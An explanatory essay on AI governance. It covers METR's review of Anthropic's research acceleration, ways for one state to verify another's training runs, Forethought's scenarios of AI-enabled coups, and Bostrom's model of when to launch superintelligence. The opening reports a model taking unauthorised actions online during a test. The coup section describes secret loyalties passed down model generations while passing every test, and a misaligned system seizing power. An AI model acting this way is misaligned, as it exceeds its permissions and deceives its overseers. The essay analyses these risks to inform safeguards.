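Outside testing can itself cause incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. If governments require more outside testing, they will also have to make sure that testers can contain the models they test.

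### What METR could see inside Anthropic

Outsiders need a company's internal records to check its claims. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is probably the closest look at a frontier developer's records that any outsider has published. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters for control because faster progress leaves people less time to study each model before the next one arrives.

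METR's staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. METR's own list, which thezvi quotes, shows how much they could examine:

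- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the answers used for grading
- records of how training methods had become more efficient over time
- training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents
- internal surveys, and documents on research that AI had done by itself

Anthropic held back a few items that it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR could therefore analyse the models' scores but not test whether they were right.

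### How firm the estimate is

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025 and got a ratio of 1.9.

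METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty in this figure. As Brinsa explains, it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not in which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, it got estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

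thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and not a lasting change in speed. That is much harder to argue once unreleased internal models are included. Outsiders who can study only the models a company releases may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

It's also unclear how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but Anthropic's own staff disagreed with one another about the share.

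In informal polls, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and even if it were accurate, the company would not progress 12 times as fast. Suppose that 55% of the time needed to produce a better model is staff work that AI speeds up twelvefold, and the other 45% is waiting for training runs that AI doesn't speed up. The new total is

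0.45 + 0.55 / 12 ≈ 0.50

of the old one, so progress is only twice as fast.

METR said its estimate could be wrong in either direction, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Progress could also accelerate further as AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no major obstacle to this in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times and was not confident.

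### What Anthropic redacted, and why

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, to say that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. In uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's text, METR says it described or otherwise explained every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

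Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he said the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and publishing them could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

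The argument that disclosure would give rivals a roadmap is stronger for training methods than for growth rates, because a rival can't copy a growth rate. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material is about training methods and how much is about growth rates without seeing the pages.

### The August risk report

METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

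METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

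The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader would probably have assumed a figure like 1.5, and would not have learned that the company was unsure. An outsider could discover the discrepancy only by reading both versions.

METR had already criticised Anthropic in its May review of the company's February risk report, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. These criticisms are some evidence that METR doesn't simply defer to the company that gives it access.

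### What a reader can conclude without the evidence

Outsiders can be fairly sure that development at Anthropic has sped up. METR reached that conclusion independently, McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and part of the benchmark evidence is public. The size of the speed-up is much less certain. METR's estimate of a factor of about two relied on redacted evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

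The finding that nothing obvious will stop further acceleration matters most for the future, but it deserves the least confidence, because the supporting analysis is missing and METR's view kept changing as it learned more. A reader who wants to know whether Anthropic will be moving three or four times as fast in a year has little more to go on than the informed opinion of a few people.

Others could check the evidence without making it public. A second evaluator could read the same unredacted records and publish its own estimate before seeing METR's. If one team estimated 1.3 and the other 2.5, readers would learn that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. thezvi suggests that Congress should see the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Either would be better than relying on one team. METR's later agreement as an embedded evaluator allows only narrow redactions, so its next assessment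 may be easier to judge.

Anthropic at least invited the scrutiny. METR had no comparable access to OpenAI's or Google's research records for this assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether those companies are accelerating faster. METR ran a wider pilot with several developers earlier in the year, but acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company that refuses access avoids the kind of criticism Anthropic received in November, which is a good reason to make access compulsory.

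### What one country can see of another's AI projects

Rival states can't expect access like METR's. They have to begin with what they can observe from outside or count during an inspection.

| Sign of a large training run | How another state could observe it | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, registers and counts on site | Smuggled or unrecorded chips |
| Power | New substations and power lines, and records from the grid | What the electricity is for |
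| Data centres | Satellite images of buildings and cooling equipment | Whether the machines are training a model or serving customers |

The biggest projects are hard to hide because of their size. Suppose a developer wants to perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold, in ninety days. If each Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, the developer needs about 13,000 chips. Including servers and cooling, the chips would draw roughly 18 megawatts, about as much as 15,000 American homes. A foreign government has a reasonable chance of spotting a site that size, and the largest data centres are many times bigger.

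A run of 10^24 operations in the same time needs only 130 chips and about as much power as a large supermarket, too little for any satellite to pick out. MIRI's draft treaty sets its cap at that level, so it relies on registered chips and on-site inspectors. More efficient chips will make runs of both sizes easier to hide.

Small experiments and new algorithms are even harder to observe. A researcher can test an idea on a few machines and describe it in an email. Another government might learn of it through a spy or an employee who talks, but it couldn't count on either. METR found that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed while training compute grew no faster than before, so a foreign inspector who tracked that growth perfectly would have had no warning.

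### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are used for. They could require the developer to save a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals during training, along with the code and data used in between. Inspectors would later choose some intervals at random, repeat the training for each, and check whether they get nearly the same weights. The match doesn't have to be exact, because different machines round numbers slightly differently.

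If the developer has falsified a fraction *q* of the intervals and the inspectors repeat *k* of them, the chance that they catch at least one false interval is about

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If 5% of the intervals are falsified and inspectors repeat 60 chosen at random, the chance that they include at least one falsified interval is about 95%. In a run of 1,000 intervals, the inspectors have to redo only 6%.

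However, the inspectors need the code, data and weights, which a state would want to keep from a rival. They could run the checks on sealed machines that report only whether the results match, but each side would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the machines. The method also covers only training that the developer has declared. It can't detect a second run on unregistered chips, or show that a model trained within the rules is safe.

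### How far the United States and China have gone

The United States and China have talked about AI, but have not agreed to let each other inspect anything. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither side can check how the other makes that decision.

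The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for AI incidents. If one country's models attacked systems in the other, the hotline would help both governments avoid mistaking an accident for an act of war. But governments can report only the incidents they know about. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its own incidents, and even a completely honest US government couldn't have reported it before then. A hotline also doesn't help either country find incidents that the other wants to hide.

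Low trust makes verification more necessary but also harder to arrange. The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem with nuclear weapons. For years they relied mainly on satellites, because the Soviet Union saw on-site inspections as a cover for spying and resisted them. For AI, the easiest first step would probably be for two governments to privately exchange lists of their large data centres, since each already knows about many of the other's sites and could check the list against them.

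### What a convincing trial would look like

Verification will be convincing when people have tried hard to defeat it and failed. To test evaluations of models, one team could train a dozen versions of a model, give some of them a hidden fault, and hand them all to evaluators who don't know how many are faulty. The evaluators' score would be the share of faults they found and the number of sound models they wrongly flagged. To test checks on companies, a referee could slip a few altered records into the data given to evaluators and see whether the evaluators notice.

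The United States and China could do something similar in a few of their own data centres, using old models that are already public so that neither side risked its secrets. The host would start training runs larger than it had declared and try to conceal them, telling only a neutral referee the dates. The inspectors would report what they thought had happened at each site. Both governments would agree beforehand on what counted as success.

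Measuring how often inspectors miss hidden runs would take many trials. If they caught all 20 hidden runs in a test, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 60 hidden runs without a miss, that limit falls to about 5%. False alarms matter too, because any one of them could end an agreement. If inspectors carry out 1,000 checks of honest sites a year and are wrong 1% of the time, they will make about ten false accusations a year.

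The hosts would also have to cheat as well as they can, with help from their intelligence services, because a trial against careless cheats would show very little. Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about, so each country would have to hide a small cluster of chips on its territory and give the other a few months to find it.

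## Does control lead to broad benefit?

Even if inspectors confirmed that a superintelligent system does exactly what its owner tells it to do, they still wouldn't know what the owner would ask for. An obedient system serves whoever commands it, so solving the control problem leaves the political problem of getting powerful people to use AI for the common good.

A ruler today depends on other people. A president who wants to jail the opposition needs police officers to make the arrests and soldiers to control the streets, and some of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, argues that AI could remove this check because a leader could replace the officers and soldiers with systems that never refuse.

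### How a small group could take power

Forethought considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. The simplest danger is that such systems are openly loyal to one person. A president could insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. Designers rushed by the threat of war might then train the robots to follow both the law and the president without deciding which takes priority, and the robots would carry out some illegal orders. The president might have no plan for a coup when the army buys the robots, since any leader would like obedient staff.

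Loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company could order the systems that do its research to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation. That generation would do the same to its successor, until the army was using systems that passed every test but would follow his instructions. Researchers have already trained models to hide their goals, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. The training also took a lot of technical work, which someone at a large company would probably notice, but if AI did that work, there might be no employees involved who could discover it.

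A few people could also have abilities that nobody else has. Executives might use an unreleased model without its safeguards, and once AI research accelerates, a lead of a few months could give them a very large advantage. They could hack into the army's robots or have automated factories build weapons. They wouldn't need to control the whole army. Some of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 needed only a few battalions, because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

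Forethought gives no probabilities for these scenarios. A private drone army would need factories, materials and electricity, which are hard to hide. A gradual takeover by an elected leader seems more likely. The leader could replace civil servants with compliant AI systems, use them to enforce tax and licensing laws strictly against opponents, and ask them to find legal loopholes in the checks on his power. Each step might be lawful, and no single step would look like a coup.

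Someone who attempted a coup this way would also take a large risk. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power on their behalf and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check, so a misaligned system could take power for itself. This should deter a careful plotter, but perhaps not one who wrongly believes the system is loyal.

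### Safeguards, and the limits of obedience

Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. Independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties. They would have access to the model's inner workings, its training data and ideally the training code. Staff would record a digital fingerprint of the weights as soon as training ended and keep it in several safe places, so that people could later check whether anyone had altered the model. Armed forces would buy AI from several unconnected suppliers, and no single person would command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup.

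An AI system that refuses to help with a coup must be able to disobey the person in charge. This conflicts with the narrow sense of control, in which people can always direct the system. Somebody also has to decide in advance which orders the system should reject. "Follow the law" is clear enough when a general orders robots to surround parliament, but much less clear when the president and the supreme court disagree about what the law is. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo asks whose side an AI should take if the government and the company's leaders are in conflict. A small group would probably decide this in private unless the law required otherwise.

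Forethought also wants more people to have access to advanced AI, but its advice depends on the ability in question:

- Few people should have military abilities, and several government bodies should supervise their use.
- Cyber abilities should go first to people who protect critical systems, and more widely after that.
- A company's employees and outside auditors should have the AI that does AI research, so that nobody can create a secret loyalty too sophisticated for others to detect.
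- Strategic advice should usually be available to everyone. If that is too dangerous, people in all political parties should still have it.

Restricting a dangerous ability to fewer people reduces the risk of terrorism, but the danger of a coup is greatest when only one person or group has the ability. Forethought therefore opposes a single national project unless other risks make one necessary. Nobody outside such a project would have AI good enough to audit its systems, and the army would depend on one supplier. If a government went ahead, Forethought would want legislators, courts and preferably allied countries to oversee the project. A single project might still be worth the danger if it ended a reckless race, but its supporters should have to explain who could stop its director.

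A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that some people seize power only when they happen to have an easy opportunity, which safeguards can prevent. A government also can't rewrite a supplier's contract by itself, though it can put a lot of pressure on the supplier.

### Whether openness spreads power

The anti-monopoly argument for openness assumes that publishing research and models spreads power. Bostrom argued in 2017 that openness could strengthen or weaken the already powerful, depending on whether hardware or ideas are the bottleneck.

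If hardware is the bottleneck, openness favours whoever has the most compute, so influence over the future roughly follows present wealth and power. If ideas are the bottleneck, openness helps small groups. Under complete secrecy, each group has to make every discovery itself, which gives a large laboratory a disproportionate advantage. If everything is public except one last idea, a group's chance of finding that idea is roughly proportional to its size. If one laboratory with 1,000 researchers competes against 100 groups of ten, the small groups together have a 50% chance of succeeding first when the chance of success is proportional to size, but only a 1% chance when it is proportional to the square of size. Openness would therefore make it much more likely that a little-known group would win, and that group could then monopolise the result.

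Hardware looks like a tighter bottleneck than ideas in 2026. AI now does much of the work of finding new ideas, and it runs on chips, so a company with more compute can find more ideas. The United States and China control most of that hardware, so someone in Kenya who downloads an open-weight model gets a useful tool but very little influence over superintelligence. This would change if someone found a way to train a frontier model on a few hundred chips.

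### Who decides, who gains and who bears the risk

| Approach | Who decides | Who receives the gains | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Anyone with a copy and enough compute | Users everywhere, and especially owners of compute | Everyone, including people who opposed the release |
| Restricted access | The developer and its government | Approved users first, and others if the holders share | People without access, if the holders abuse their position; everyone, if they lose control |
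| Outside oversight | The developer, within limits set by a regulator | Mainly the developer's owners and customers | The public, though with more warning |
| Pacing | Whoever can raise the limit | The same people as without a limit, but later | Everyone, though less if developers use the time well; people who die waiting bear the cost of delay |
| A ban | The governments that enforce it | Users of existing AI and permitted tools | People whom superintelligence would have saved, and people under surveillance |

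Restricted access leaves those who have it most free to keep the gains, and a ban prevents anyone from getting them. Oversight can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but an inspector who approves a safe one has no say over who can afford it. Pacing gives people time to agree on how to share the gains, but ownership will stay the same unless someone uses that time to change it.

Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world with a single coordinated decision-maker at the highest level. That decision-maker could be a dictator or an institution through which billions of people have a say. Someone can therefore oppose rule by a small group and still want a world body strong enough to enforce a ban or a safety limit. The difficulty is building one that no small group can take over.

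### Promises to share the gains

Developers could commit to sharing the gains before anyone knows which company will succeed. In a windfall clause, a company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever reach a noticeable share of the world economy. Suppose world output is $100 trillion a year and a company promises half of all profits above 1% of that. If it made $3 trillion in profit in a year, it would give away $1 trillion, or about $120 for every person alive. No company has ever earned close to that much, so signing would cost nothing today, but no leading AI company is known to have signed such a clause.

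A windfall clause has two obvious weaknesses. A company can spend its income on more data centres and never report the profit. It might also become so powerful that no court could make it pay, which is most likely if it earns the kind of windfall the clause is meant to share.

OpenAI came closest to such a promise. From 2019 it capped investors' returns at a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything beyond that would go to its nonprofit parent. *What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means* (Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati, 2025) reported that the company would replace investors' profit-sharing units with ordinary stock.

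A nonprofit gets more from ordinary stock than from a cap on investors' returns if the company is moderately successful, and less if it is spectacularly successful. Suppose that under the cap investors get the first $1 trillion and the nonprofit gets the rest, while under ordinary stock the nonprofit owns a quarter of the shares. If the company returns $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets nothing under the cap and $250 billion from its shares. If the company returns $10 trillion, it gets $9 trillion under the cap and $2.5 trillion from its shares. OpenAI gave up the cap, which would have mattered most if the company built superintelligence.

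Another of OpenAI's arrangements, the AGI clause in its agreement with Microsoft, ended in April 2026, as Willison concludes from the new terms. OpenAI had said publicly that Microsoft's licences did not cover AGI and that the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built it. heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* says instead that the clause gave Microsoft the right to end the agreement at that point. Under the new terms, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

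OpenAI's nonprofit kept its formal authority over the company. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) reports that under an agreement with California's attorney general, the nonprofit appoints the entire board of the public benefit corporation that now runs the business. Palazzolo and colleagues suggest that OpenAI changed its restructuring plans partly to avoid a long dispute with Delaware, whose attorney general also oversees the nonprofit. OpenAI's history suggests that a promise is more likely to last if a public official can enforce it. But a public benefit corporation, which Anthropic was also set up as, only lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit and doesn't entitle the public to any of the money.

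The public could instead own part of the companies. A government could buy or be given shares and pay everyone a dividend, as Alaska does with its oil money. But Forethought's work suggests that income from AI could make governments less accountable, as income from natural resources often does, because they would depend less on taxpayers. Giving people their own shares, or using an independent fund that ministers can't spend, would therefore be safer than sending all the money to the treasury.

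Ownership would not settle who decides whether to build superintelligence. A national vote would be fairer than a decision by a company's board, but the United States has only about 4% of the world's people, and everyone else would bear the same risk. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and the chip industry across democratic countries. It also argues that agreements to share power are feasible only before AI begins to improve very rapidly. The timing matters because a developer or country that has already won has little reason to bargain. In late 2026, the leading companies were close enough that each still had reason to insure itself against losing.

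### What a year of delay costs people alive today

If superintelligence could cure most diseases, people would die during any delay who might otherwise have lived. Bostrom's figure from 2017, that almost 1% of the population dies each year, allows a rough calculation of how much safety a delay has to buy. It assumes that:

- success would immediately save everyone still alive from death by disease and ageing
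- failure would kill everyone
- only people alive today count, and they all count equally

Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if developers launch now, *q* the chance if they launch a year later, and *d* the share of people who die in that year. Launching now saves a fraction 1 − *p* of people on average, and waiting saves (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*). Waiting is better if

*p* − *q* > *d* × (1 − *q*)

With *d* at 1% and a present risk of 10%, a year's delay has to cut the risk by about 0.9 percentage points to be worth it for present people. At a present risk of 50%, a cut of about half a point is enough, because the people who die while waiting would have had only an even chance of being saved. So the required cut is roughly one percentage point, or somewhat less if the risk is high.

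Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, developed a fuller version of this argument. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI could keep everyone's chance of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, then launching at a risk *x* of killing everyone gives people more expected years of life when

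(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. This startling figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If AI extended the average remaining life to only 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Developers can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year and works out the best time to launch. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times, among others:

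| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting achieves little when safety improves very slowly, and a short wait is enough when it improves very fast. The longest waits come when safety improves at a moderate pace and the risk is high.

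Bostrom's model probably overstates the harm of short delays. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he assumes that 2.5% of people die every year. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75% of the population a year. With that rate in his formula, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from 8 months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged, but the best wait would still be several years.

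Bostrom also expects safety work to go faster once researchers have the finished system to study. In one version of his model, developers already have AGI, and the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is 1.3 years whether the starting risk is 20% or 50%. His advice, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then be ready to pause before using it widely. Following it would require a developer or government to stop when the temptation to continue is strongest, possibly with rivals a few weeks behind.

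### Whose lives the calculation counts

People would choose different launch dates. Someone aged 85 or with a fatal illness has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait decades for a safer system. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off, many of whom are sick or poor, favours an earlier launch.

But his calculation assumes that the worst-off would get the treatment. Suppose the company or government that owned the system gave it to only 1% of people, while everyone else lived out their usual 40 years. The average would be about 54 years, and the highest acceptable risk in the choice between launching now and never would fall from 97% to 25%. The one-year rule would change too. If only half of humanity would benefit, a year's delay would cause half as many deaths, so it would have to reduce the risk by only about half a percentage point.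 Anyone who argues for speed because people are dying therefore needs a credible plan for sharing the benefits.

Other critics reject the way the model values people's lives. One commenter on the paper objects that it counts years and quality of life but leaves out much of what people want, such as a future for their children or a world they can understand. Another says that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom replied to commenters that he does not hold this view all things considered. He thinks the interests of people now alive are one part of a sound moral view, and that it helps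 to analyse them separately.

### How future generations change the answer

For someone who weighs all future generations equally, a year's delay matters far less than a catastrophe. If humanity's future could last a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk means an expected loss of ten million years. Deaths during the delay still matter on this view, but they are a tiny part of what is at stake.

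This doesn't mean waiting forever, because a nuclear war or an engineered plague could destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from AI against these background dangers instead of against ordinary deaths. It is best to launch once another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by no more than the background danger would lower it. If that danger is 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29 years, compared with 8 months in Bostrom's model for people alive today.

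Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warns that much larger risks would be rational for people who care only about their own survival, so better safety techniques might not always make the world safer. A selfish leader who would hold back at a 60% risk might launch at 30%, when everyone else would still want to wait. So it matters who decides, even if everyone agrees on the size of the risk.

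Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that even people who put the far future first have many other ways to do as much good as by preventing extinction. Preventing a permanent dictatorship is a plausible example, since AI could help a ruler and his chosen successors stay in power indefinitely.

How a pause works therefore matters as well as how long it lasts. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where there is less public scrutiny and a greater danger of a coup. To enforce the pause, governments might also build a powerful surveillance system and keep it afterwards. A 29-year wait could greatly reduce the risk from misaligned AI and still leave future generations worse off overall if it put a few officials in charge of both the AI and the police.
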